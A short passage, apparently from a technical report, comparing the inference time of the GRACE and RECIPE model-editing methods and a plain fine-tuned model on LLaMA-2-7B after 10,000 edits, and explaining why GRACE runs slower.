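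Tests by Chen and colleagues support this. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, inference took 94 milliseconds with GRACE, 60 with RECIPE and 59 with a fine-tuned model with no router. They say GRACE is slower because its lookup reduces how much the hardware can do in parallel. RECIPE searches an equally long table, but only once per question and outside the language model.
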